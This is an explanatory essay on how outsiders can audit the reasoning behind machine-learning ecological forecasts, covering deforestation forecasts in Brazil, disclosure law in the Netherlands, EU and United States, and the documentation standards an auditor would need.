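# How outside parties can audit the reasoning behind AI ecological forecasts

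## Ecological forecasts and what in them can be audited

An ecological forecast is a checkable statement about the future state of a population, a species' range or an ecosystem, ideally with a probability attached. Ecologists forecast harmful algae in lakes, grazing on dry rangeland, accidental catches in fisheries and forest clearing. Many newer forecasts use learned models, whose internal rules are fitted to data by machine learning rather than written by a person. Auditing such a forecast means finding out why the model predicts what it does and whether those reasons are sound. An external auditor neither built the forecast nor answers to the people who did.

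### Forecasts, projections and maps

In *Near-term ecological forecasting for climate change action*, Dietze, White and colleagues (2024) focus on forecasts from a day to a decade ahead. They argue that a well-made forecast is specific and quantitative, so observations can prove it wrong. One of their examples is Forecasting Lake And Reservoir Ecosystems, a system that managers of drinking-water reservoirs use to improve water quality. Its forecasts can be checked against later measurements in the reservoir.

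A projection is a prediction that holds only if a stated scenario comes about, such as a map of where a tree species could grow in 2100 if warming follows a given path. A map of present or past conditions is not a prediction, even if making it took a lot of computing.

Brazil's National Institute for Space Research (INPE) may soon offer all three. Its Prodes system measures how much forest people have already cleared. In the Amazon, they cleared 3,335 km² between August 2025 and July 2026, the lowest figure since the series began in 1988, according to OVALE's *Inpe receberá R$ 147 milhões para prever riscos ambientais com IA* (2026). INPE is to receive R$147.6 million for a system that would also forecast which regions are most likely to lose vegetation in the short term and produce long-term projections under different economic, climatic and policy conditions. Readers may see all three as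 coloured maps of the same territory.

Wording can also blur the line between a forecast and a projection. *PrevisIA 2024* (2024), a summary from Imazon, a Brazilian research institute that forecasts deforestation, put 8,959 km² of Amazon forest at risk if clearing continued at its current pace. Strictly speaking, that condition makes the total a projection, but Dietze and colleagues count some scenario-based projections as part of forecasting. An auditor has to settle early which one a figure is because a projection, unlike a forecast, may miss because its scenario never happened rather than because it was wrong.

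### How a model arrives at a prediction

In this invented example, a district has a few hundred ponds and a protected species of newt. A learned model estimates the probability that newts will occupy each pond in 2030, and planners use those probabilities to decide where to allow building.

An ecologist could make the same prediction with a process-based model, whose equations people wrote to represent known mechanisms such as birth, death and dispersal. A very simple one for a single pond would be:

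N(t+1) = s·N(t) + r·N(t) + a

Here N(t) is the number of adult newts in year t, s is the share of adults that survive to the next year, r is the number of young per adult that reach adulthood, and a is the number of newts that arrive from other ponds. The ecologist estimates s, r and a from field studies, starts from this year's count and runs the equation forward to 2030. Because survival and arrival depend partly on chance, she varies the values at random and repeats the run thousands of times. The share of runs that end with newts in the pond is her probability that the pond will have newts in 2030. An outsider can dispute each quantity separately, although large process-based models can also become opaque.

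The learned model is trained on survey records. For each surveyed pond, the builders have a set of inputs x (such as area, shade, distance to the nearest occupied pond and surrounding land cover) and a record of whether the surveyors found newts. The model is a function, p = f(x; θ), where p is the probability of newts and θ is the model's adjustable numbers, or weights. Training begins with arbitrary weights. The computer calculates p for the surveyed ponds, measures how much the results differ from what the surveyors found, changes the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats. To make a forecast, the builders then feed in the conditions they expect in 2030. If the surveyors found newts mostly in ponds near woodland, the fitted function will give such ponds high probabilities, whether newts need woodland or the surveyors searched those ponds more thoroughly.

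A species distribution model uses environmental conditions to predict where a species occurs. A "deep" version uses a neural network, which passes the inputs through many layers of weighted sums. Each layer turns its input into a new list of numbers, called a learned representation. When a model's builders release this list for others to use, it is called an embedding.

Embeddings matter here because of foundation models. *Towards ecologically meaningful foundation models*, by Gardiner, Cerbone and colleagues, describes these as large models that developers first train on substantial data, mostly without human labels, and then adapt to particular tasks at much lower cost. Developers can do the initial training by hiding part of the data and adjusting the weights until the model can reconstruct it. Instead of measuring shade or land cover, the builders of the pond model could take an embedding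 of each pond's surroundings from a foundation model for satellite images and fit a small model to those embeddings. An auditor would then have two models to examine, and the people who built the small one might know little about the foundation model.

A world model is a learned model's representation of how the environment works, which it uses to make predictions. It can be explicit, as when one component calculates the pond's next state from its present state and the builders can run it forward year by year. More often it is implicit, made up of whatever regularities about newts and ponds were stored in the weights during training. An auditor can read the assumptions about nature in the equation above but has to infer those in a learned model. The learned model may also represent less about how the environment works than the quality of its predictions suggests.

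### What exists now

Gardiner and colleagues hold that no complete ecological foundation model exists yet. Their paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* is a plan for building one that would combine data on genes, organisms, communities and environments, represent interactions between species as a network, and carry its uncertainty through to its predictions. The University of Oxford's announcement of the paper, *Scientists set out roadmap for the next generation of AI in ecology*, also states that there is no finished model.

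Some of the parts already exist. Gardiner and colleagues point to AlphaEarth and TESSERA, two foundation models that turn satellite imagery into embeddings for the whole globe. These embeddings carry information on vegetation structure and land-use change, but they are coarse compared with the small habitats many species depend on, are not sufficient under dense canopy or in water, and do not represent ecological processes. Deep species distribution models also exist, and they can match and sometimes beat older methods such as MaxEnt, a standard statistical tool, particularly over large areas. These gains often fade when the species is rare, when tests keep training and test sites apart in space, and when the model has to predict outside the conditions of its training data, so a forecast for a protected newt in 2030 is close to the worst case.

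Outsiders can already find such forecasts in use against deforestation. Imazon launched PrevisIA in 2021 with Microsoft and Fundo Vale. The tool estimates where in the Brazilian Amazon people will clear forest during the next deforestation year, which runs from August to July. Its inputs include past clearing, distance to roads and rivers, topography, distance to protected areas and socioeconomic data. Imazon's *AI for Forecasting and Preventing Deforestation in the Brazilian Legal Amazon* describes how prosecutors in the state of Pará receive the results, down to single rural properties. The prosecutors check whether clearing had a permit, and if it did not, they can impose fines, embargo the land or suspend licences.

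Imazon labels each forecast by the year in which its season ends, so the 2022 forecast covered August 2021 to July 2022. The comparison of its recent totals with INPE's uses the same convention. The 2025 forecast comes from IHU (2024) and the 2026 forecast from a Tempo.com article, *PrevisIA* (2026). INPE's figures come from OVALE and the agency's own *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2025 é de 5.796 km2* (2025).

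| Season | PrevisIA forecast | INPE's figure |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 to July 2024 | 8,959 km² | 6,518 km² |
| August 2024 to July 2025 | 6,531 km² | 5,731 km² (first estimate 5,796 km²) |
| August 2025 to July 2026 | 5,501 km² | 3,335 km² |

The forecast was too high each time, by 65 percent in the latest season. Imazon publishes its forecasts in the hope that people will act on them and prove them wrong, so the totals cannot show whether an overshoot came from a faulty model, from enforcement that worked, or from a fall in clearing unrelated to PrevisIA.

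Imazon also measures accuracy by location, and reported an average of 73 percent within four kilometres for 2021 to 2024. The Tempo.com article gives 68 percent over five years. If both are plain yearly averages, the figure for 2025 alone was about 48 percent. Imazon attributes the drop to the decline in deforestation.

INPE runs a forecast with a much shorter horizon, developed with the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro and the federal environmental agency, Ibama. Cué La Rosa, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) described the research behind it, which looked two to four weeks ahead. The operational version identifies the areas at highest risk up to 15 days ahead, and Ibama and the Amazon's municipalities can use it to plan inspections, according to a developer's account in Superinteressante's *Novo mapeamento com Inteligência Artificial ajudará a prevenir desmatamento na Amazônia*.

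Google's ForestCast is a published method, and its developers name possible users but no actual ones. Purves and Stanton (2025), in *Forecasting the future of forests with AI*, explain that the model takes in a whole tile of satellite pixels and gives every pixel a risk of deforestation. In the preprint, *ForestCast*, which covers Southeast Asia, deep learning models did better than a random forest, an older method that pools many decision trees. The team also tried three kinds of input: satellite images, derived layers such as slope and distance to roads, and "change history", a map of which pixels had already lost their forest and when. To their surprise, the best models did just as well with the change history alone. A model can therefore match the best available accuracy with no information about roads, cattle or law enforcement beyond what past clearing reveals. Its world model, if it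 has one, may include little more than how clearing spreads.

### Four meanings of "reasoning"

People who ask for the reasoning behind a forecast may want any of four things, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

They may mean the modellers' choices and assumptions. INPE's *Modelo de Risco de Desmatamento para Amazônia Legal* (2025), a set of workshop slides, records several of these. Officials and modellers chose the input variables at a workshop in 2022, and the project team refined them in 2023. The team divided the region into cells of 25 by 25 kilometres, so the inputs cannot distinguish two farms in the same cell. Raul Queiroz Feitosa, one of the developers, says in Em Tempo's *Mapeamento com IA pode prevenir desmatamento na Amazônia* that the team tested four AI approaches and chose the one with the best balance between accuracy and computing power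 required. A team with more computing power might have picked another. In the pond example, somebody decided which surveys to trust and how low a probability must be before houses may go up, and studying the model's weights will not reveal the reasons for those decisions.

The reasoning behind a forecast may mean how its outputs depend on its inputs. If a pond became shadier and nothing else changed, would its predicted probability fall, and by how much? An auditor can answer this by querying the model, without inspecting its internals. ForestCast's developers did something similar when they trained models on different sets of inputs. Attribution methods assign each input a share of a prediction, and INPE's list of software for its forecast includes one, SHAP. The answers describe a particular model and may not hold for another model or for the forest. Imazon counts unofficial roads among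 its most predictive inputs, while ForestCast performed just as well without them. These findings can both be true, because 95 percent of the Amazon's accumulated deforestation lies within 5.5 km of a road, so a map of past clearing already shows roughly where the roads are.

They may mean the computation inside the model, the steps from input to output. INPE's forecast uses XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts the cells by a series of yes-or-no questions about their inputs. According to training slides from TerraBrasilis, INPE's platform for geographic data, each new tree learns to predict the error that the earlier ones left, and the forecast is the sum of the trees' outputs. A person could follow one tree by hand, but hardly hundreds. In a neural network, even a single step is a sum over numbers that aren't labeled with what they represent. Researchers use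 tools such as probes and sparse autoencoders to look for meaning in them.

Or they may mean an explanation in words, such as a letter to a developer that says a pond's probability is low because it is isolated from other ponds. A modeller might have written that sentence from an attribution or from general knowledge of newts, and a language model could have produced it without either. The sentence can therefore be true of newts without describing how the model reached its result. A verbal account can also misdescribe the method, as happened with PrevisIA. The Tempo.com article describes it as artificial intelligence that predicts deforestation. Imazon's method note describes a risk model built on spatial statistics, with AI used to find unofficial roads in satellite images, which then feed into that model. An auditor who relied on the article would look for a neural network in the risk model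 rather than in the road detection.

### Who the outside auditors are

An auditor's questions depend on how the forecast can affect them. A regulator who must approve the use of the pond model wants to know whether it is reliable enough for planning decisions in this district as far ahead as 2030. A court, which comes in later, asks more narrowly whether the planners had good grounds to rely on the model and gave reasons that match what they did.

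Pará's prosecutors can notify landowners in advance of their property's risk level. An owner whose farm is rated high-risk will want to know why, whether the data about the farm are correct, and what would change the rating. The forecast's average accuracy across the Amazon does little to answer these questions about a single property.

Indigenous communities may want the forecast to be right, because it can bring help. PrevisIA classed 357 km² of Indigenous land as at risk for 2026. The Kayapó territory in Pará, long under pressure from illegal gold mining, was prominent among the threatened areas. Imazon does not list mining among the model's inputs. The roads that miners open may serve as a proxy, and a community could fairly ask how good a proxy they are. It could also ask who controls the data. Gardiner and colleagues warn against taking data or knowledge from Indigenous communities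 without recognition, a share of the benefits or local control.

Campaign groups tend to test public claims. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Imazon, Open data to save forests* credits PrevisIA with helping to save 71 percent of the 15,000 km² it flagged in its first year. A group could challenge this claim by asking how much of that forest would have survived anyway. If each flagged patch had a 29 percent chance of being cleared without PrevisIA, about 71 percent of the forest would be expected to survive without it.

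Other scientists usually want enough material to repeat the work and look for where it fails. ForestCast released its training and evaluation data partly for this purpose, and said outsiders might learn from the data why the model makes certain predictions.

Independence is a matter of degree, and the bodies best placed to question a forecast are often too involved in it to count as external. Ibama helped choose the inputs of the forecast that now guides its inspectors. Imazon lists the Pará prosecutors' office among the organisations that developed and implemented the PrevisIA project. Ibama and the prosecutors' office know these forecasts well, but they would be auditing work they contributed to.

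## What the law lets outsiders demand to see

An outside auditor can demand to see a model only if a rule requires its holders to disclose it. Most such rules apply to public bodies. Lawmakers generally wrote them with documents in mind, and judges have applied them to models whose equations people wrote by hand, so how much of a learned model they cover is often debatable.

### The Dutch nitrogen judgment

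The fullest judicial account of what a government owes objectors comes from the Netherlands. Nitrogen from livestock, traffic and industry settles on protected bogs and heaths and damages them. In 2015 the Dutch government started a programme, the PAS, that let provinces permit new sources of nitrogen because forecasts showed the total falling. Applicants had to use AERIUS, a tool that calculates how much nitrogen a farm or road will deposit on protected land. Outsiders had the same trouble seeing how AERIUS reached its results as they have with AI models, although it is not a machine-learning model.

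In December 2015 the province of Noord-Brabant used the programme to permit six livestock farms that deposit nitrogen on two protected bogs. A local conservation group, Werkgroep Behoud de Peel, appealed. Among other things, it complained that outsiders could hardly find out what assumptions, forecasts and calculations the programme and AERIUS were based on.

The Council of State (Raad van State), the highest Dutch court for such cases, ruled on 17 May 2017 in *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (ECLI:NL:RVS:2017:1259). The judges accepted that a six-year programme has to work with assumptions and margins. But European habitat law allows a permit only if no reasonable doubt remains that the protected area will be safe, and nobody can judge that without seeing the choices, data and assumptions behind the forecast. The judges wrote that the programme can be a "black box" to someone contesting a partly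 automated decision, who cannot check how the authority reached it and so goes to court at a disadvantage.

To prevent this, the responsible ministers had to publish the choices they had made and the data and assumptions they had used. They had to publish all of it in good time, in a form accessible to third parties, and without waiting for a request. Outsiders had to be able to assess the material, or have an expert assess it, and to dispute it with reasons. A judge had to be able to use it to review the decision.

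The judges then applied this standard to the forecast. The programme expected average nitrogen deposition to fall from 1,830 moles per hectare per year in 2012 to 1,535 in 2020. Its own measures accounted for only 50 moles of this 295-mole drop, and existing policies were supposed to deliver the rest. Yet the Dutch environmental assessment agency had reported that ammonia concentrations in the air had not fallen since 2000, although emissions were down by almost 70 percent since 1990. The agency could not yet explain the difference. The province said the forecast took this into account, but the documents did not show how, and the judges found the forecast insufficiently explained. They also could not trace the assumed farm closure percentages to the report the province cited. The judges rejected the group's objection to the assumed economic growth of 2.5 percent a year, because the group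 gave no detailed grounds and they saw no reason to think the figure too low.

RIVM, the Dutch public health and environment institute, has concluded that AERIUS processes emissions and models deposition correctly. This doesn't contradict the judgment, because a tool can calculate correctly from a trend that nobody has justified. RIVM's review was not an external audit, because it compared AERIUS, which RIVM had taken over in 2015 and 2016, with RIVM's other systems.

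Failing to publish had consequences, but they came slowly. The Raad van State told the ministers to repair the defects, since the permits depended on the programme. It also asked the European Court of Justice whether the programme was lawful at all, so it stayed the appeals. It declined to suspend the permits in the meantime, and the farmers could use them at their own risk.

The judges wrote that the duty to publish applied "in this case". Benhadi (2019), a Dutch legal commentator, reads the ruling more broadly in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, as confirming a recent line of case law that requires public bodies to disclose the inputs to any partly automated decision. An objector to the pond forecast would need that broader reading. The phrase "choices, data and assumptions" also fits a learned model less well than a hand-built one, because nobody chose the learned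 model's weights, and they are neither raw data nor stated assumptions. The objector could argue that no expert can assess the forecast without the weights, but the 2017 judges did not have to decide that.

### Environmental information in Europe

The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on environmental rights, and Directive 2003/4/EC, which carries the treaty's rules on access to information into EU law, let anyone ask a public authority for environmental information that it holds or that someone else holds for it. The applicant doesn't have to show an interest in the matter. Under the directive, the authority has one month to answer, or two if the request is large and complex. If it refuses, it must give its reasons in writing. The applicant can then ask for reconsideration and, after that, go to a court or another independent body.

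Whether a model counts depends on the definition of environmental information, which does not mention models or code. The definition covers information in any material form about the state of the environment, including biological diversity, and about plans and other measures likely to affect it. It also covers the economic analyses and assumptions used for those measures. Newt surveys and land-cover maps easily fit this definition. A memo that sets the probability below which houses may be built probably does too, because it is part of a plan that affects the ponds.

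It is less clear whether outsiders can demand to see code. An authority could argue that a program is a tool for producing information about newts and contains none itself. The applicant could reply that the fitted weights do contain some, because they record how the presence of newts varied with shade, distance and land cover across the surveyed ponds. Her argument is stronger for the weights than for the surrounding software, but the legal definition does not clearly include or exclude either.

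An authority may still withhold some of the information the directive covers. It may refuse to release unfinished material or internal communications, and it may protect commercial confidentiality or intellectual property, which matters if a company built the model. It must read these exceptions narrowly and weigh them against the public interest. It may also refuse if disclosure would harm the environment itself, and the directive gives the location of rare species as an example. It is sensible to protect newts this way, but an auditor needs their locations to check whether the surveyors searched woodland ponds more thoroughly than others. The authority must release whatever it can separate from the protected part, so the auditor could at least ask for the survey records without coordinates.

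The right also covers only information that the authority holds or that others hold for it. If the pond model uses embeddings from someone else's foundation model, the planners may hold only the embeddings.

### Requests for models in the United States

In the United States, which is not a party to the Aarhus Convention, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the agency must release them unless it can show that one of nine exemptions applies. Agencies that want to withhold a model tend to cite Exemption 5, which protects internal deliberation so that officials can speak frankly before they decide.

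In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Judge Lynch, 2020), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered an agency's refusal to release part of a forecasting model. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used a program called OMEGA to forecast which technologies carmakers would adopt to meet an emissions standard, and at what cost. In August 2018 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, requested the unreleased versions. EPA missed the legal deadline and NRDC sued. EPA then released three of the four components that NRDC still wanted, but withheld the "core model", which did the calculations.

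The court ordered the core's release. Any EPA views on costs, technologies or targets were in the input files. The core performed the same calculations on every run, and Lynch compared it to "a specialized calculator". Releasing it could reveal which analytical tools EPA had, but not why the agency had built them or whether it meant to use them. Lynch distinguished an earlier case in which a court let a health agency withhold the programs behind an epidemiological study. The scientist in that case had kept rewriting her software as her hypotheses changed, so the programs revealed her thinking.

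Once trained, a learned model applies the same calculations to every pond, much as OMEGA's core did to every carmaker. But the court relied on a clean separation between inputs that contained judgement and a core that did not. In a learned model, the builders' judgements about which surveys to include, or which errors matter most, shape the weights. The training scripts may also contain ideas that the builders tried and dropped, so an agency would probably have a better chance of withholding those scripts than of withholding the finished model.

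NRDC won on 1 April 2020, about twenty months after its request. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*, the lower court gave EPA until 7 June to release OMEGA's core model. By then, EPA and the federal road safety agency had issued the vehicle rule that NRDC wanted to examine. The database also records that the groups tried and failed to speed up the process so that they would have more time with the model before deciding whether to ask the agencies to reconsider. The proposal for that rule had relied on the road safety agency's model, which EPA had criticised for consistently overestimating costs. OMEGA would have given outsiders a second forecast to compare with that model's.

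### The 2025 order on federal science

In principle, President Trump's Executive Order 14303 of 23 May 2025, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025), would spare outsiders much of that wait. It requires agencies to publish the data, analyses, models and, where applicable, source code behind scientific information that they expect to have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions. Officials may not use Exemption 5 to withhold such a model unless the head of the agency authorises it in writing after notifying the White House science office.

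The order also requires officials who use a model to document uncertainties, including how these carry through the model, and to be open about how likely their assumptions and scenarios are. When they communicate the model's results, they should mention any assumption that materially affects those results.

A large exception covers risk models that guide enforcement or select its targets. An American version of the Brazilian forecast that helps Ibama plan inspections could therefore be withheld, even though the landowners it flags would have good reason to question it. The rules also protect confidential business information, require agencies to publish only what is practicable, and let the White House budget office waive any requirement.

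The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, and alleged violations go to a process inside the agency. Someone who wants a model can still file a FOIA request and point to the restriction on Exemption 5. If the agency refuses, she has to win under FOIA itself, as NRDC did.

The order gave the science office 30 days to issue guidance, and agencies then had 60 days from its publication to update their policies and report. The Department of Justice explained the rule on Exemption 5 and the enforcement exception in a notice to agencies about the order's implications for FOIA. These administrative steps guide officials in handling requests, but they do not show that usable models have reached the public.

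Supporters see the order as a remedy for research that nobody can reproduce. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025) presents it as a way to rebuild public trust. Marlo Lewis of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "sea-change in national policy" in *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*. An auditor of ecological forecasts has reason to welcome the part about models and code, even if she disagrees with the rest.

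Critics worry about political control. A senior appointee, possibly a presidential one, runs the process for handling alleged violations. This person can also have scientific information corrected and refer staff for discipline. The order tells agencies to protect dissenting scientific views, but the people who judge whether agencies comply answer to the same leadership.

The order also treats pessimistic and optimistic forecasts unequally, restricting "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions without an equivalent limit on overly optimistic ones. Its two examples of bad forecasting, a climate scenario with very high coal use and a projection for right whales, both concern overstated harm. Officials who made the newt forecast too pessimistic could violate that restriction, while those who made it too optimistic would mainly have to disclose their assumptions.

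### How courts review a model

The courts had already reviewed the whale projection. Under the Endangered Species Act, the National Marine Fisheries Service must give an opinion on whether a federal fishery is likely to jeopardise a protected species. Judge Ginsburg (2023), in *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service*, described how the Service did this for the North Atlantic right whale, of which about 368 remained.

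From 2010 to 2018, the Service documented two deaths or serious injuries from entanglement that it could trace to the United States. It could not trace most entanglements to any country, and it believed that most deaths went unseen, so it assigned half of the untraced deaths and half of the unseen ones to American fisheries. On these and other assumptions, it estimated that gear from the federal lobster and Jonah crab fisheries killed about 46 whales per decade. It then projected the population over five decades, using worst-case values where the data were uncertain, and acknowledged that the model "very likely" overestimated the likelihood of decline.

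Lobster fishers sued, and on 16 June 2023 the appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled for them. The Act requires the Service to use the best available data to determine what is "likely", which the court took to mean more likely than not. The Service believed that Congress had told it to give endangered species the benefit of the doubt, but it relied on a sentence in a 1979 congressional report, which the court held is not law. The judgment (D.C. Circuit, 2023) directed that the opinion be set aside for the two fisheries and sent a related rule on fishing gear back to the Service, though the rule stayed in force.

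The court did not decide whether half was the right share of deaths to assign to American fisheries. Ginsburg wrote that the figure had little empirical support, but that the gaps in the data might bias it in either direction. He could not tell how the Service would have chosen without its presumption in favour of whales. American courts judge an agency's decision on the reasons it gave at the time, and the Service had put its presumption in writing.

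A learned model could have the same tilt without any written statement that a lawyer could quote. Suppose the builders of the pond model trained it to count a missed newt as ten times worse than a false alarm. The model would give higher probabilities of newts, and only someone who saw the training settings would know that a person had chosen this. A challenge like the lobster fishers' would therefore require those settings to be disclosed first.

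Ginsburg wrote that courts would defer to the Service when it makes a reasoned prediction, and expected that it usually could. If an effect is too uncertain for that, the Service must disregard it. *Turning Tides*, a comment in *Ecology Law Quarterly*, argues that the ruling stops the Service from using "predictive models for assessment of jeopardy". Taken literally, that overstates the ruling, since courts would still defer to reasoned predictions. The argument is stronger for species with few data, where a model may give a very wide range of outcomes and the ruling makes that uncertainty count against protection.

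Only people injured by a decision can bring such a case. The lobster fishers qualified because the gear rule would cost them $50 million to $90 million over six years. Conservation groups had challenged the same opinion from the other side and won in the lower court. Winning leads to a new decision with new reasons, but the outcome may be the same, and the winner does not necessarily get a copy of the model.

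### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, unlike the other rules here, was written for learned models, but its heaviest duties don't apply to most ecological forecasts. Those duties, such as risk management, technical documentation and human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product that needs outside certification, or a safety component of one, or if its intended use is listed in the Act's Annex III. The annex covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It doesn't include nature conservation or land-use planning, so the pond model would not count as high-risk, even if many houses depended on it.

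A few ecological models might qualify as high-risk under another entry. A forecast of harmful algae could qualify if a water company used it as a safety component in supplying drinking water. A deforestation forecast rates land, but the law enforcement entry might apply if a European enforcement authority used it to assess how likely a particular owner was to commit an offence. Classification depends on intended use, so the same model could be high-risk for one user and unregulated for another.

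High-risk status would require developers to show regulators their technical documentation on request, but it would not open the model to the public. Article 86 gives people a narrower right to ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of a decision, if the decision is based on a high-risk system and significantly affects them. That right doesn't cover critical infrastructure, so people who drink the water could not use it to question the algae forecast.

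None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

### What an objector to the pond forecast would get

Suppose a resident objects to building houses beside a pond where the model predicted a low probability of newts. The table applies each rule to the four things she might mean by the model's reasoning. The American rows assume that a federal agency made the decision, because neither FOIA nor the 2025 order binds a local planning office.

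| Rule | Choices and assumptions | How outputs depend on inputs | Computation inside the model | Explanation in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AERIUS judgment | Yes, without a request, if courts extend the duty beyond nitrogen | Only if a court finds she cannot assess the forecast otherwise | Undecided | Reasons for the assumptions she disputes |
| Directive 2003/4/EC | Yes, if the authority has them on record | Existing test results, or her own tests if she gets the model | Undecided for code and weights | Only what somebody has already written |
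| FOIA | Yes, unless they form part of internal deliberation | Her own tests, if she gets the model | Probably the finished model, less likely the training scripts | Only what somebody has already written |
| 2025 US order | The agency should publish them | Her own tests, if the agency publishes the model | The agency should publish the model and its code | A statement of uncertainties and main assumptions |
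| US court review | The reasons the agency gave | No | No | The agency's stated reasons, which the court tests |
| EU AI Act | No | No | No | No |

An outsider does best when she asks about choices and assumptions, which officials routinely write down and courts are used to examining. The Dutch duty is the most useful to her because the authority must publish this information without being asked. She would learn which surveys the planners trusted and why they set the threshold where they did.

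Somebody has to run the model to find out how the prediction responds to shade or distance. FOIA and the directive cover existing records, and neither requires an agency to run a new test for her. With a working copy of the model, she or her expert could both query it and inspect its internals. Source code alone would show how the builders trained the model, but she would also need the fitted weights to reproduce the forecast for her pond.

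If the planners tell her that the probability is low because the pond is isolated, she could demand the data behind that claim under the Dutch judgment. Under American law, a court could compare the claim with the reasons the agency gave when it made its decision. Neither step would show that isolation lowered the model's probability. To test that, she needs the model and the inputs for her pond, and NRDC's experience is a reason to ask for them well before the planners decide.

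## The records and access an auditor needs

A resident who wants to check the forecast for her pond should ask for a disclosure file with the data, code, versions, choices and archived forecasts she needs to check how the builders arrived at the probability. If she asks only for "the model", she may receive a file of weights that she can't run, or a version that the planners no longer use. For some tests she will also need to query the model or look inside it.

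No single standard covers the whole file, but ecologists have written several that cover parts of it. TRACE, which Schmolke and colleagues proposed in 2010, is a format for documenting models that support environmental decisions, from the first statement of the problem to the final tests. *A standard protocol for reporting species distribution models* (Zurell, Franklin and colleagues, 2020) introduced ODMAP, a checklist named after its five sections: overview, data, model, assessment and prediction. *A community convention for ecological forecasting* (Dietze, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) explains how members of the Ecological Forecasting Initiative (EFI), an international network of forecasters, label and store their forecasts. *Adaptive Preregistration for Modelling* (Gould, Fraser and colleagues) provides a template for preregistration, in which modellers record their plans before carrying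 them out. The newest is a governance checklist in *Artificial intelligence and decision support in applied ecology* (Ammar, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which calls for high-stakes models to come with audit-ready documentation.

### Purpose, data and preprocessing

The file should open with the model's purpose and the decision it will inform. Zurell and colleagues ask modellers to say whether a model is for explanation, mapping or transfer. Mapping fills the gaps between surveyed places, within the area and period of the training data. Transfer applies the model to another place or time. If the builders designed the pond model to map where newts live now, and the planners used it to forecast 2030, an auditor could see the mismatch from a statement of purpose. Gould and colleagues, drawing on a 2014 update of TRACE, also want modellers to name the decision-makers and say how far anyone can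 reasonably extend the results.

A record of the decision should include the threshold. Suppose the planners allow building wherever the probability of newts is below 20 percent. With a dated record, an auditor can tell whether they chose 20 percent before or after they saw which plots it would open to building. Ammar and colleagues call for decision thresholds to be documented before a system is used where its results may support enforcement, and the same precaution would make sense for planning.

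An auditor also needs to know where the records came from, how surveyors chose their sites, what the modellers removed and how they obtained their absences. ODMAP has fields for all of these. An "absence" may be a pond where someone looked for newts and found none, or a pond that nobody visited. Surveyors can also miss newts that are present. If they find newts on 60 percent of visits to ponds that have them, they will miss them 40 percent of the time with one visit, but only about 6 percent of the time with three independent visits. A model trained on ponds with different numbers of visits will partly learn where surveyors went back. An auditor can check for this if the file gives the number of visits to each pond.

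She can also compare the raw records with those the modellers used. Modellers often remove duplicates, outliers and old records for sensible reasons, but if most of the old records came from one valley, the cleaned data may contain almost nothing about it. Some data are discarded before they reach the modellers. Certain field recorders analyse sounds or images on the spot and keep only the results. Ammar and colleagues want minimum logs and a record of what these devices discarded, because deleted recordings can't be rechecked.

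Preprocessing covers everything the builders did to the inputs before training. They might have merged wet woodland and conifer plantations into one category, "woodland", or averaged land cover over squares a kilometre wide when the pond is 20 metres across. Either step could hide what matters to newts. They might also have dropped one of two closely related inputs, such as shade and distance to woodland. If they kept shade, later explanations will attribute to it an effect that may be due to distance to woodland. An auditor who sees only the final list of inputs would not know about the one that was dropped. Environmental datasets also change over time, so Zurell and colleagues ask modellers to report each dataset's version and download date.

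### Versions, settings and validation

An auditor could mistakenly test a different version of a model from the one the planners used. To prevent this, the EFI convention gives separate identifiers to the model, its version and each run. Dietze and colleagues say that the version should change whenever forecasters recalibrate the model or switch data sources, but that models that keep learning from new data need a new version only when the underlying algorithm changes. The weights of such a model could therefore differ between two forecasts with the same version number, so an auditor should ask for a saved copy of the weights behind each forecast.

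The settings include the choices that shaped training, such as how heavily the builders penalised a missed newt compared with a false alarm. Ammar and colleagues add the model's architecture (how its parts fit together) and the composition of its training data. The file should also contain the code, because a program may not match its description. For example, the code might pass distances in metres to a model built for kilometres. Gould and colleagues, again following TRACE, separate checking the code from checking whether the model represents nature well.

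For validation, ODMAP distinguishes the data modellers use to fit models, the data they use to choose between models, and independent test data for estimating the final model's error. Suppose the builders trained twenty models, scored them all on the same fifty ponds and reported the best score. If each model's true accuracy were 80 percent and the models' errors were independent, the best score would typically be about 90 percent. Real models tend to make many of the same errors, which makes the best score less inflated, but an auditor can estimate the inflation only if she knows how many models the builders tried.

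Published papers rarely list the failures. *A Framework for Questionable Research Practices in Ecological Modelling* describes how questionable practices like this bias the literature towards results that look strong and conclusive. If the modellers preregistered their plan, an auditor can compare it with what they eventually did. Under Gould and colleagues' preregistration template, modellers set the criteria for a good fit before calibrating the model and disclose any earlier contact with the data.

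Strict preregistration would suit modelling badly because building a model usually involves trying things and revising them. The "adaptive" template therefore lets modellers depart from the plan if they record what they changed, why, and which results prompted the change. That log may be more useful to an auditor than the original plan. An American agency might try to withhold it as internal deliberation, so it is better to agree on its release before the work begins.

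### Uncertainty, limits and archived forecasts

A single probability for each pond may leave out information that the planners need. Suppose two neighbouring ponds each have a 50 percent chance of keeping their newts. If their fates are independent, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one pond keeps them. If both ponds depend on the same dry summers and always keep or lose their newts together, the chance is only 50 percent. Forecasters who run a model many times with varied values can estimate this chance from the individual runs. Dietze and colleagues strongly prefer storing the runs to storing summaries such as averages, which lose the connections between places and dates. A learned model that issues one number per pond has no such runs to store, unless its builders train several versions or generate runs in some other way.

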